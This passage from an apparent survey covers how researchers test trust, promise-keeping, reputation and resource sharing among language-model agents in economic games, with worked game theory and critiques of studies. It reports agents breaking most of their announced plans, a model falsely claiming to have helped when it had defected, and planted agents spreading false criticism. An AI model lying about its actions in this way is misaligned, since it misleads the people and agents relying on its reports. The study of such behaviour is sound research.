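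They tried to build trust in 24 ways, including small talk, scripted conversations between old friends and instructions to trust the partner. They then measured trust in one of three ways:

- The model answered 18 questions from a psychological scale for close relationships, such as whether its partner was dependable.
- It chose how to act in 36 investment games with budgets of $10, $1,000 or $100,000.
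- It answered a contentious question after its partner had argued against the answer it would normally give.

Small talk greatly raised the trust GPT-4o reported in its partner, while DeepSeek's questionnaire answers barely changed. With larger budgets, DeepSeek invested less after some of the attempts to build trust. Every type of attempt made the models easier to persuade overall, even though the argument stayed the same. Buyl and colleagues found that correlations between the three kinds of measure (questionnaire answers, investments and persuasion) ranged from weak to strongly negative.

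These correlations show whether an approach that raises one measure also raises another, but not whether a model that reports more trust also invests more. Before any trust-building, Gemini invested the least of the three models but changed its answers the most often, which is a small hint about the second question.

The investment score also combines different kinds of games. Only two of the twelve game templates are trust games. One involves giving a gift, and two are public goods games that double contributions or multiply them by five. With two players, each dollar contributed returns $1 or $2.50 to the contributor, so investing costs the player nothing and requires no trust. Scores from games that all require trust might agree better with the other measures.

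The results are still a good reason not to rely on a questionnaire, since a few friendly messages can change the answers. The persuasion test is more useful to a designer who worries about manipulation. But a model that changes its answer may defer to anyone who argues with it, so the test needs a condition with an unfamiliar or untrustworthy partner.

### Stated beliefs and play

A model's answers may not predict how it plays, even when the questions are about the game itself. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B how people's characteristics affect trust. For example, a model ranked age groups by how much they would trust others. The same model then played the investor as 50 different personas. The researchers compared its ranking with the amounts it sent using a rank correlation,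 which is 1 when the two orders match and −1 when they are reversed.

Across nine characteristics, the median correlation ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question. Llama 70B's ranking of age groups was the exact reverse of its play when the question was about trust in general, but matched its play perfectly when the question was about dollars sent. But Llama 8B's median correlation fell to 0 with the question about dollars. These figures are rough because some characteristics, such as citizenship, have only two values, so the correlation can only be 1 or −1.

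Reminding the models of their own stated beliefs before they played raised the median from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 70B and from 0.40 to 1 for Llama 8B, but lowered it from 0.40 to 0 for Gemma. In a separate test over several rounds, the models predicted how much they would send to a trustee that always returned a fixed amount. Their predictions were usually less accurate for rounds further ahead.

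This study used models that are now old and had them play human characters. Still, the gap resembles one seen in 2023, when GPT-4 correctly predicted a partner's moves but failed to act on its predictions. A designer who asks an agent how it will treat a partner should also run the game and compare the agent's answer with its behavior.

### Recovering a model's expectations

A single question also gives little idea of how firmly a model holds an expectation. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tried to recover a model's prior, which is the range of returns it expects before it sees any evidence. Their method, iterated in-context learning, works as follows:

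1. Pick a starting share, such as 0.9.
2. Invent five past trust games in which the investors sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9. The trustees received $75 in total, and each of those dollars goes back to the investor with probability 0.9.
3. Show the model the five results and ask what share a new trustee will return.
4. Use the model's answer as the new share, invent five more games and ask again in a fresh prompt. Repeat this for 30 rounds.

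The starting share gradually stops mattering because the model's prior affects every answer. Suppose a model expects trustees to return a share of 0.37, and this prior carries as much weight as evidence from $17. In each answer, the $75 of invented evidence then has a weight of 75/92 and the prior 17/92. Ignoring chance, a chain that starts at 0.9 falls to 0.80, 0.72 and 0.66, and reaches 0.38 by the twentieth answer. A chain that starts at 0.1 rises towards 0.37.

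The invented games vary by chance, so the answers settle into a distribution around that value. Yan and colleagues treat this distribution as the model's prior. They ran 270 chains for each of 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026, and most chains settled within 20 rounds. GPT-4.1's answers were closest to the human data. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 predicted lower returns, and the answers of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B clustered around two values.

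The centre of the spread is more reliable than its width. The theory behind the method assumes that each answer is a random draw from the model's beliefs, but a model prompted for a single prediction may give its average expectation instead. If the model in the example above always did this, the chains would have the right centre, but their standard deviation would be about 0.08 instead of 0.11. The human comparison has a similar problem, because Johnson and Mislin pooled the averages of whole experiments, which vary less than individual people do.

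Despite the paper's title, the method mainly measures what a model expects from others. Yan and colleagues prompt the model to act as a researcher and predict what a stranger will return. They also checked whether the resulting prior predicted GPT-4.1's own returns when it played the trustee. The typical error was 0.119 with the model's prior, 0.127 with the human data, and 0.161 with a prior that treats every share as equally likely. The model's prior therefore predicted its own returns only slightly better than the human average did.

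The expected return also depends heavily on how the prompt describes the investor. GPT-4.1 predicted a return of about 45 per cent to an investor described as warm and competent, but 18 per cent to one described as neither. On a $10 investment, the first investor would get back about $13.40 and the second about $5.50. Warmth alone raised the prediction to 35 per cent, and competence alone to only 20 per cent.

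### Promises before play

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, conference paper, July 2026) studied whether agents do what they say they will do. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then chose an action. It then gave each of the others a trust score from 1 to 5, and saw those scores again when it planned the next round.

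The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In groups made up of a single model, agents acted against about 49 per cent of their announcements across the six games. In about four fifths of these cases, the agent's private plan already differed from its announcement. No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Claude followed all its announcements in a game where the group's reward depends on the member who makes the least effort, but acted against 62 per cent of them in a game where one player must volunteer to bear a cost for the group.

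The diner's dilemma shows why a broken promise is hard to interpret. Five diners agree to split the bill equally. An expensive meal gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, and a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. Ordering the expensive meal adds $5 to a diner's enjoyment but only $1.20 to their share of the bill, so each diner does better by ordering it, whatever the others order. If everyone orders it, each gains $2, compared with $3 if everyone orders the cheap meal.

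| Five agents of the same model | Announcements broken | Average payoff | Average trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 96.7% | 2.00 | 1.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.7% | 2.00 | 2.58 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 98.4% | 2.99 | 1.07 |

The Llama agents broke the most promises and gave each other the lowest trust scores, yet they cooperated almost perfectly. They said they would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one. The GPT agents said they would order the cheap meal and then ordered the expensive one. The Claude agents were more honest, but mostly because they said they would order the expensive meal and then did.

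Honesty can also increase without any gain in cooperation. In a public goods game, GPT and Claude broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and fewer than one in ten in the last. The payoffs imply that by then Claude's agents were contributing about 2.1 of their 5 tokens and GPT's almost nothing, which means GPT's agents were mostly announcing truthfully that they would free-ride.

### Who gained in mixed groups

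Shi and colleagues also mixed the models. In the table, which covers the diner's dilemma, a lone agent always makes the first announcement.

| Group | Average for the minority | Average for the majority |
|---|---|---|
| One Llama, four GPT | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama, four Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| One GPT, four Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| One Claude, four Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
| Two Llama, three Claude | 0.64 | 3.34 |
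| Two Llama, three GPT | 4.38 | 1.53 |

Llama agents lost money to the others in every mixture except the last. A lone Llama agent did even worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. The payoffs depend only on how often each side orders each meal, so we can infer those frequencies from the payoffs. The lone Llama agent must have ordered the cheap meal in about 30% of rounds with the GPT agents and about half the rounds with the Claude agents, while the others almost always ordered the expensive one.

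The same calculation for the last row implies that the GPT agents ordered the expensive meal in only about a tenth of rounds, although groups of five GPT agents always ordered it. This result is surprising enough that it should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk, meaning non-binding statements that don't directly affect payoffs. Their data only partly support this. When one Llama agent played among Claude agents, Claude's actions matched Llama's announcements 80 per cent of the time, while Llama's actions matched Claude's announcements only 55 per cent of the time. Llama also broke nearly all of its own announcements when it played with copies of itself, which is odd if it treats announcements as commitments.

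Trust scores were a poor warning sign of exploitation. The lone Llama agent's average trust in the Claude agents rose from 2.1 in the early rounds to 3.3 in the later ones, even though it earned an average of only 2 cents a round. The scale may have contributed to this. Its lowest score covers both lying and defecting, and its highest describes an agent that reliably follows through, so an agent that announces a selfish choice and then makes it can earn a high score.

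The prompts may also have encouraged deception. Every agent was told to maximise its outcome and was asked separately what it would do and what it would announce. The published prompts omit the number of rounds remaining, so agents had little reason to protect a reputation for honesty. The private plans are also model-generated text and may not reflect what drove the model's choice, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge. Repeating the study without the planning stage, and with a clear statement of what an announcement means, would test how much these features matter.

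### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on what a designer needs to know about an agent.

| Question | Useful measure | Misleading substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Will it risk resources on a partner? | Amount sent, compared with the no-return and lottery controls | A questionnaire about trust |
| Will it repay a partner? | Share returned when it plays the trustee | Its prediction of what others return |
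| Will it keep its word? | Announcements compared with actions, along with the effect on others' payoffs | Trust scores from its partners |
| Can a partner talk it into something? | Changes of answer when the argument stays the same and the partner varies | Amount invested |

Live matches can leave some of a trustee's responses untested, since an investor who sends nothing gives the trustee nothing to return. An experimenter can instead ask the model how much it would return for each whole-dollar amount an investor could send, from $1 to $10, using a fresh prompt each time. The answers also show whether the model returns a larger share to investors who send more.

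## Testing reputation and indirect reciprocity

In a single trust game, a trustee gains nothing by returning money to a stranger. The trustee can gain by returning it if other investors hear about it before deciding whether to trust the same trustee. Researchers study this incentive with the donation game, in which a donor can pay c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. When each pair meets only once, any reward for donating has to come from other players who know what the donor did.

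### How well known a record must be

Suppose that helping gives the recipient b = 3 points and takes c = 1 point from the donor, and that everyone is a donor in half of their games and a recipient in the other half. Donors help unless they know that the recipient has refused others, and they know a recipient's record with probability q. Over two games, one in each role, a player who always helps gains 3 points and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. A player who always refuses loses nothing and gains 3 points whenever the donor does not know its record, for an average of 3(1 − q). Helping earns more if 2 > 3(1 − q), or q > 1/3. The general condition is q > c/b, which Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1998.

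The reward for helping comes later, so the incentive to help also depends on how likely the match is to continue. If players alternate between the two roles, the condition becomes δq > c/b, so at δ = 0.9 the chance q of knowing a record must exceed 0.37. When everyone knows every record, the threshold for δ is c/b, the same as for two GRIM players in a donation game. Universal refusal is still an equilibrium, like universal defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

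The rule also depends on how the model represents reputation. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, reputations and donations are continuous, and incomplete information mainly changes how fast the population settles.

### Judging a refusal

Donors need to know what someone did and have a rule for judging it. Nowak and Sigmund proposed image scoring, in which helping improves a donor's reputation and refusing harms it, whoever the recipient was. Suppose Cat meets Ben, who has refused others. If she refuses him, she saves 1 point, but the next donor will refuse her if they know about it, and she will lose 3 points. When q, the chance that the next donor knows, is above 1/3, she does better to help Ben. Nobody then has a reason to punish people like Ben by refusing them, although cooperation depends on that punishment. According to *Social norms and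 group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists showed that image scoring cannot keep cooperation stable when players sometimes fail to give the help they intended.

Other rules, which theorists call social norms, take the recipient's reputation into account. The table shows how four norms judge the donor.

| Norm | Helps a good person | Refuses a good person | Helps a bad person | Refuses a bad person |
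|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Simple standing removes Cat's dilemma, because she can refuse Ben and stay good. To see how much difference this makes, suppose four people start with good reputations and Ben refuses Ann for no reason. After that, everyone helps good people and refuses bad ones.

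| Game | Under image scoring | Under simple standing |
|---|---|---|
| Ben meets Ann | He refuses and becomes bad | He refuses and becomes bad |
| Cat meets Ben | She refuses and becomes bad | She refuses and stays good |
| Dan meets Cat | He refuses and becomes bad | He helps and stays good |
| Ben meets Dan | He refuses and stays bad | He helps and becomes good again |

One unprovoked refusal leaves three of the four people with bad reputations under image scoring and none under simple standing.

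In 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for norms that sustain cooperation despite errors, and found eight, now known as the leading eight. These norms can also depend on the donor's own reputation, which makes eight cases to judge instead of four. All eight norms give the same judgment in five of the cases. Helping a good person earns a good reputation and refusing one earns a bad reputation, whatever the donor's own reputation, and a good donor who refuses a bad person stays good. Either judgment is allowed in each of the other three cases, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. The eight include simple standing and stern judging, but not image scoring or shunning, which give a good donor a bad reputation for refusing a bad person.

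Murase and Hilbe (2023) explain in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* that when all information is public, populations that use the "leading eight" norms cooperate fully and resist invasion by other norms. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) identified every norm that is stable under public assessment, even when people sometimes act or judge wrongly, and recovered the leading eight.

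### When observers disagree

When information is public, everyone holds the same opinion of Ben, even if that opinion is mistaken. If people form their own opinions, one misunderstanding can spread. Suppose Ann considers Ben good and Cat considers him bad, and both see Dan help Ben. Under stern judging, Ann concludes that Dan is good and Cat concludes that he is bad. They now disagree about two people, and will disagree about anyone they see help or refuse Dan.

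If each observer misreads one action in a hundred, two observers see different actions about 2 per cent of the time. Under image scoring, they disagree about roughly 2 per cent of people, because the recipient's reputation doesn't affect the verdict. Under stern judging, each disagreement about a recipient normally becomes a disagreement about the donor. Once everyone has acted as a donor ten times, the observers disagree about 17 per cent of people, and after fifty times about 43 per cent. The limit is 50 per cent, the same as if they judged people at random. Simple standing falls between the two, because a disagreement about the recipient carries over to the donor only when the donor refuses to help.

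Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, found that most of the leading eight strategies become unstable when people misperceive each other's actions. Even when one of them evolves, frequent errors can reduce cooperation considerably. *Quantitative social norms favor the evolution of cooperation*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes the later evidence more pessimistically, as suggesting that none of the eight can stabilise cooperation under these conditions.

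Hilbe's team also had early numerical evidence that people make fewer errors and cooperate more if they can talk to each other, according to *Scientists develop new and more realistic model of human interaction* (2018). Gossip could therefore help in two ways, by raising q and by bringing people's opinions back into agreement.

### Evidence from people

Claus Wedekind and Manfred Milinski tested indirect reciprocity in 2000 by letting students give money to others who could never repay them. The students gave more often to those who had been generous to someone else. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* cites many later experiments with the same general result, and the 2009 experiment by Camera and Casari, described earlier, is also consistent with it.

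It is less clear which norm people use. In 2001, Milinski and colleagues planted a player who always refused, then examined how people treated those who had refused this player. Simple standing counts those refusals as justified, but the results fitted image scoring better. Image scoring is also easier to apply. To use simple standing, Dan has to know both that Cat refused Ben and what Ben had done before. People with limited memory might therefore use image scoring, even though it leads them to punish justified refusals.

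### How language models judge donors

A prompt can give a language model both the recipient's reputation and whether the donor helped, so limited memory need not lead it to use image scoring. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models to judge donors in 43,200 short descriptions. Each description gave both facts, and the model had to call the donor good or bad. The topics and names varied, with the names suggesting different genders and cultures.

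All the models except Llama 2 7B generally approved of helping good recipients and disapproved of refusing to help them. Most also approved of helping bad recipients, which placed these models between image scoring and simple standing. Newer and larger models tended to be closer to simple standing. Llama 3.3 70B was the only one close to stern judging. Grok 2 and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed no consistent rule.

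Pires and colleagues then simulated populations of 100 players who judged each other by these norms and copied strategies that earned more. When b was five times c and reputations were public, players cooperated about 96 per cent of the time under stern judging, 75 per cent under simple standing, 51 per cent under image scoring and 24 per cent under shunning. With private opinions, cooperation under Llama 3.3 70B's norm fell almost to zero. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm, which was close to image scoring, produced only moderate cooperation, but that cooperation fell much less. These results fit the calculation about disagreement, and they mean that no norm is best for every reputation system.

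When the researchers also prompted some of the models to maximise cooperation, all of those models moved towards image scoring. That could help where opinions are private. But with public reputations, moving from simple standing to image scoring would lower cooperation from about 75 to 51 per cent in the simulation. Designers should therefore test what a norm does in a population, instead of asking a model for a norm that promotes cooperation.

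These results concern only how models judge others. A model that calls a donor good for refusing to help a defector might still help defectors itself, so researchers also need to watch models play the game.

### Groups that gossip

Vallinder and Hughes tested indirect reciprocity in 2024 with donation games across generations of agents. The agents that earned most survived, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before forming their own. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, point out that cooperation in this study depended on favourable starting conditions, and that the matches had a known end, so cooperation was not an equilibrium. In a 2025 study by Ren and colleagues, agents updated reputation scores from their own encounters and from gossip, and used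 the scores to decide which connections to keep. The study included altruistic agents from the start, so it is hard to tell whether reputation alone would have been enough to produce cooperation.

Zhu and colleagues told all their agents to be self-interested, far-sighted and rational. Nine agents played 36 rounds with b = 5 and c = 1. In each round, one agent chose whether to help another, and the recipient then wrote a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Only these two agents saw the choice, but all nine could read every message. The table gives the percentage of donors who helped, averaged over five runs. Except in the "known end" column, the prompt stated that the rounds would continue indefinitely.

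| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | Written gossip, known end | Signal of 0 or 1, no agreed meaning | Signal of 0 or 1, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, not thinking | 0 | 94 | 0 | 87 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | 0 | 100 | 0 | 82 | 100 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 26 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 10 | 81 |
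| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 | 3 | 56 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 | 19 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 20 | 99 |

Without gossip, nobody else learns what a donor did, so helping brings the donor no return. Six of the eight versions never helped in this condition. Written gossip raised cooperation to at least 60 per cent for all of them. Most stopped cooperating when they knew the number of rounds, as backward induction predicts.

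GPT-4o Mini cooperated almost as much when the game had a known end as when it did not, so it was probably not calculating the value of a good reputation. Zhu and colleagues also varied the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later payoffs. Cooperation is not an equilibrium below 0.2, the same threshold as for δ. At 0.1, GPT-4o Mini still helped every time, while o4-mini and the thinking version of DeepSeek almost never did. At 0.5, o4-mini helped 97 per cent of the time and the DeepSeek model 80 per cent.

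Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, whereas chat models often cooperate even when it isn't in their interest. Their evidence for this is mixed. They count Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct as reasoning models, although neither is designed to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison because they ran the same model with and without thinking, and its results in the table are similar in both modes. The difference was larger at a discount factor of 0.1, where DeepSeek helped 27 per cent of the time without thinking and never with it.

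The experiment also included a market with six sellers and six buyers, in which selling low-quality goods always earned a seller 1 point more in the current sale. When buyers could post reviews, the thinking version of DeepSeek raised its share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent. But o4-mini's sellers offered high quality 82 per cent of the time even without reviews, so a reasoning model can also be more cooperative than the incentives justify.

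The last two columns of the table help explain why gossip works. o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98 to 20 per cent with signals that had no agreed meaning, but was 99 per cent when the prompt defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning. Zhu and colleagues argue that simple signals can't replace written messages, because four models cooperated less with signals even when they knew the meaning. With only five runs, and standard errors above 20 percentage points for some models, most of these gaps could be chance. There is stronger evidence that agents need to agree on what a report means than that they need to write it in sentences.

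Nine agents can form only 36 pairs, so a match in which no pair meets twice must eventually end. An agent that noticed this would have the same reason to defect as one that knew which round was last. The rules in the prompt don't give the number of agents, which may be why so few behaved this way. Each agent was also a donor only four times in a run, so it had little chance to lose a reputation and earn it back.

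The theory behind the experiment has the same weakness as image scoring. To prove that gossip can support cooperation, Zhu and colleagues use a strategy in which agents help anyone with no reported refusal and always report truthfully. An agent that follows this strategy and refuses a known defector will be reported for refusing and lose all future help. It would do better to help the defector, but the proof omits this case. Cooperation is still an equilibrium if one reported refusal makes everyone stop helping for good. A less drastic solution is for agents reading the log to excuse a refusal when the recipient had a bad record, which they can check because the log covers everyone.

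### Reputation as part of the reward

Wu (2026, *Gossip Agents*) studied gossip among reinforcement-learning agents that do not use language. In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents sat at random tables of five, and each chose one action to play against everyone at its table. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0. Agents formed opinions of those they saw, and could average these with their neighbours' opinions. With reputation, agents cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, and without it they learned to defect. How far the gossip spread made little difference.

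This is weak evidence for indirect reciprocity because Wu added each agent's reputation, a number from −1 to 1, directly to its reward. A steady cooperator's reputation approaches 1 and that of an agent who exploits cooperators approaches −1, a difference of 2 points a round, while defecting earns only 1 extra point. Agents therefore gain more by cooperating even if nobody treats agents with bad reputations differently. This may also be why the reach of the gossip hardly mattered. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem with their gradient-based learner by giving it no reputation bonus.

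How widely agents shared opinions mattered more in Wu's other game, where ten agents gathered apples that grew back only if they left enough behind. Agents could also temporarily remove each other from play. Sharing opinions with everyone gave the highest average return but made returns less equal. Wu suggests that when everyone knows an agent's bad reputation, the agent faces repeated punishment and has fewer chances to recover. Sharing opinions only with nearby agents kept most of the benefit without making returns less equal. Wu's agents always passed on their opinions truthfully, so the study doesn't show how lying would affect these results.

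### Setting up a test

An experimenter can control who observes whom by showing each recipient's record to the donor with probability q and telling the agents what q is. With b = 3, c = 1 and a long match, a model that responds to incentives should never help at q = 0.2 and might help at q = 0.6. As a control, the experimenter can shuffle the records among the recipients and tell the donors that they are shuffled. The records then carry no information, so a model that helps more with shuffled records than with none is responding to the mere presence of reputations. GPT-4o Mini would be a good candidate for this test.

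It also matters who writes the reports. The recipient knows what happened, but a defector that is justly refused help then reports on the agent that punished it. A third agent that watched the game would have less reason to distort what it saw. If donors also report on themselves, alongside the recipients' messages, they can defect and claim to have helped. When Zhu and colleagues allowed such self-reports, Llama 4 Maverick's cooperation fell from 94 to 15 per cent, and it told the truth 15 per cent of the time. The two figures would match if it always claimed to have helped, because its reports would then be true only when it cooperated. The thinking version of DeepSeek kept cooperating and always reported honestly.

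Showing the full history lets agents judge whether a refusal was justified, but in a large group the log soon becomes too long. Zhu and colleagues suggest retrieving only the messages about the current partner. This would save space but remove the information that simple standing requires. If Dan reads only that Cat refused Ben, he can't tell whether Ben deserved it. Each report could instead include the recipient's reputation at the time, which adds only a few words.

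False reports can be deliberate or accidental. Zhu and colleagues introduced two agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers. Accidental false reports can leave many cooperative agents with bad records if those records are permanent. If 2 per cent of reports wrongly accuse a donor of refusing, 8 per cent of agents that always help will have a bad record after four donations, and 64 per cent after fifty.

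Agents therefore need a way to recover a good reputation. Under simple standing or stern judging, helping one good person is enough, whereas a score that counts help minus refusals can take many rounds to repair. Quick recovery limits the harm from false reports, but it also means agents lose little by defecting and then apologising. To measure recovery, an experimenter can insert one false accusation early in the match, have the accused agent help everyone from then on, and count the rounds until others help it as often as before. The match needs to be much longer than four donations per agent. The study should also include a condition with fixed partners, since Tewolde and colleagues found in 2026 that reputation supported cooperation less well than repetition did.

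## Testing groups that share a resource

In the donation game, a donor can refuse to help a defector without affecting anyone else. Members of a group that shares a budget or a fishing ground can't withhold help from just one person, because everyone benefits from the resource whatever they contribute. Researchers study such groups with the public goods game, in which players pay into a common pot, and with simulations in which agents draw on a shared resource.

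### A public goods game with four players

Each of four players receives 20 points and decides how many to contribute. Each contributed point returns 0.4 points to every player, including the contributor, so the contributor loses 0.6 points and the group receives 1.6. A player who contributes c points, when the group contributes G in total, ends the round with 20 − c + 0.4G points.

| Players who give all 20 points | Each giver ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
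|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | | 20 |

A player who switches from giving everything to giving nothing gains 12 points, whatever the others do. Giving nothing therefore dominates, although all four players do better if everyone gives than if no one does. The game is a social dilemma whenever the return per point is below 1 but above 1 divided by the number of players. Many papers instead state a multiplier for the whole pot, which has to be divided by the number of players to get the return per point. A multiplier of 1.6 means a return of 0.4 with four players and 0.23 with seven.

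### Why reciprocity is harder in a group

Suppose Dan gives nothing while Ann, Ben and Cat give 20 points each. Ann can retaliate by withholding her contribution, but this takes 8 points each from Ben and Cat as well as from Dan. Dan still ends with 36 points, more than the 32 he would get if everyone cooperated, so her retaliation does not deter him. At least two of the three others must withhold to bring him below 32. Ann also now looks like a free-rider, and Ben and Cat may withhold in response.

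Cooperation can still be an equilibrium if everyone retaliates together. In a group version of GRIM, all four players give 20 points until somebody gives less, and then nobody gives again. A free-rider gains 12 points once and loses 12 in every later round, so cooperation is an equilibrium if the continuation probability δ is at least 0.5, the same threshold as in the running example. But a mistake is more likely to end cooperation in a larger group. If each player makes a mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, a group of four has a 33 per cent chance of at least one mistake in ten rounds, compared with 18 per cent for a pair.

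Players can avoid hurting cooperators if the rules let them punish one person directly. Suppose anyone can give up 1 point to take 3 points from another player. Ann, Ben and Cat can then cancel Dan's gain of 12 points by giving up 4 points between them. But each would prefer that the other two give up the points, which creates a second social dilemma. Players who care only about points would not punish in a known last round, and by backward induction they would not punish earlier either.

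### How people play

People typically contribute about half of their points at first and less as the rounds go on. In 2001 Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr helped to explain this decline by asking people how much they would give at each possible average contribution by the others. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more if others gave more, and about a third gave nothing whatever the others did.

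A single free-rider can make cooperation collapse in a group of conditional cooperators. Suppose three members of a four-player group each give 10 points in the first round and then match the average that the other three members gave in the previous round, while the fourth always gives nothing. The three conditional cooperators each give 6.7 points in round 2, 4.4 in round 3 and 1.3 in round 6, even though they would have kept giving 10 points forever if everyone else had.

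In 2000 Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. Many people punished free-riders at their own expense, and contributions no longer collapsed. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues in which people could choose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that did not. Many initially preferred the group without sanctions, but by the final rounds about 93 per cent had chosen the group with them.

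### A shared stock that can collapse

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim to test whether language models can manage a common resource. In its fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but the stock collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons. When the lake is full, the agents can catch a total of 50 tons a month and the stock will still return to 100 tons.

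When the stock is low enough for the remaining fish to double, leaving a ton in the lake resembles contributing to a public good. The agent gives up one ton now and adds two tons to next month's stock, or 0.4 tons for each of the five agents if they share it equally. If nobody catches the extra fish for three months and the lake has room for them, each agent's share grows to 1.6 tons. A selfish agent can therefore have reason to hold back, but only if it expects the others to do the same.

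Piatti and colleagues ran each model 15 times, five times in each of three versions of the simulation. GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47 per cent, GPT-4 Turbo in 40 per cent, Qwen-110B in 20 per cent and GPT-4 in 7 per cent. The other eight models in the main results never kept it going for the full year. Most of these eight used up the resource in the first month. Their agents collected about 20 units each on average, when careful management would have given each agent 120 over the year. The top three models differ by only one or two runs. All of these models are now old.

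When agents could not talk, they overused the resource by 22 per cent. Conversation may have helped them make and enforce promises, but it also let an agent that had worked out the safe catch tell the others. Sharing that information plausibly helped, because even the best models chose a sustainable catch no more than about 30 per cent of the time when asked on their own. Models that chose one more often also kept the resource going for longer.

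The same doubt applies to a prompt that Piatti and colleagues designed to encourage moral reasoning. They asked agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same, and the prompt lengthened survival by four months on average. But they also told agents that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, which was the sustainable limit. An experimenter could separate the two effects by giving one group only the limit and another only the moral question.

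*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing version with three runs per model. Large models again sustained the stock with or without the extra sentence, while smaller ones failed without it. In groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o mini, the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave more sustainably.

A selfish member can also make a group less likely to sustain its resource. In another of the 2024 tests, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a pattern before a new agent joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then cut back after the others objected. The agents could not fine or exclude the newcomer, so they could only try to persuade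 it.

### Groups that make their own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents in the same kind of fishery make laws. Agents wrote each law as a short computer program that could limit catches, move savings between members or expel someone. Software tested the program and showed its effects before a majority vote. The September 2026 study used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with five runs per model in each setting.

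Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round, or 35 for all five. When the lake could supply 50, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5 per cent without laws to 75 per cent with them. The difference could be due to chance, because it is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. In the harshest setting, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for exactly four agents, and only one group in 40 avoided starvation even with the power to make laws.

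The agents sometimes proposed expelling a member but seldom agreed to it. Across all the settings, 17 per cent of proposals would have expelled a member named in the preview, and only 1.6 per cent of these passed. In a separate test, Rehm put different versions of one law to a vote. Agents approved it 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the member who would be expelled, and 55 per cent of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing them the full program did not close the gap. A group's vote may therefore depend as much on how the ballot presents a rule as on what the rule does.

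In the harshest setting, turning on extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent, and all eleven successful groups had reduced their membership. Separately, adding a treasury of 100 units, enough to cover a shortage of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, produced the same increase, but ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Groups with the same success rate can therefore treat their members very differently, so studies should report how many members remain as well as whether the group survives.

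### Punishments and rewards

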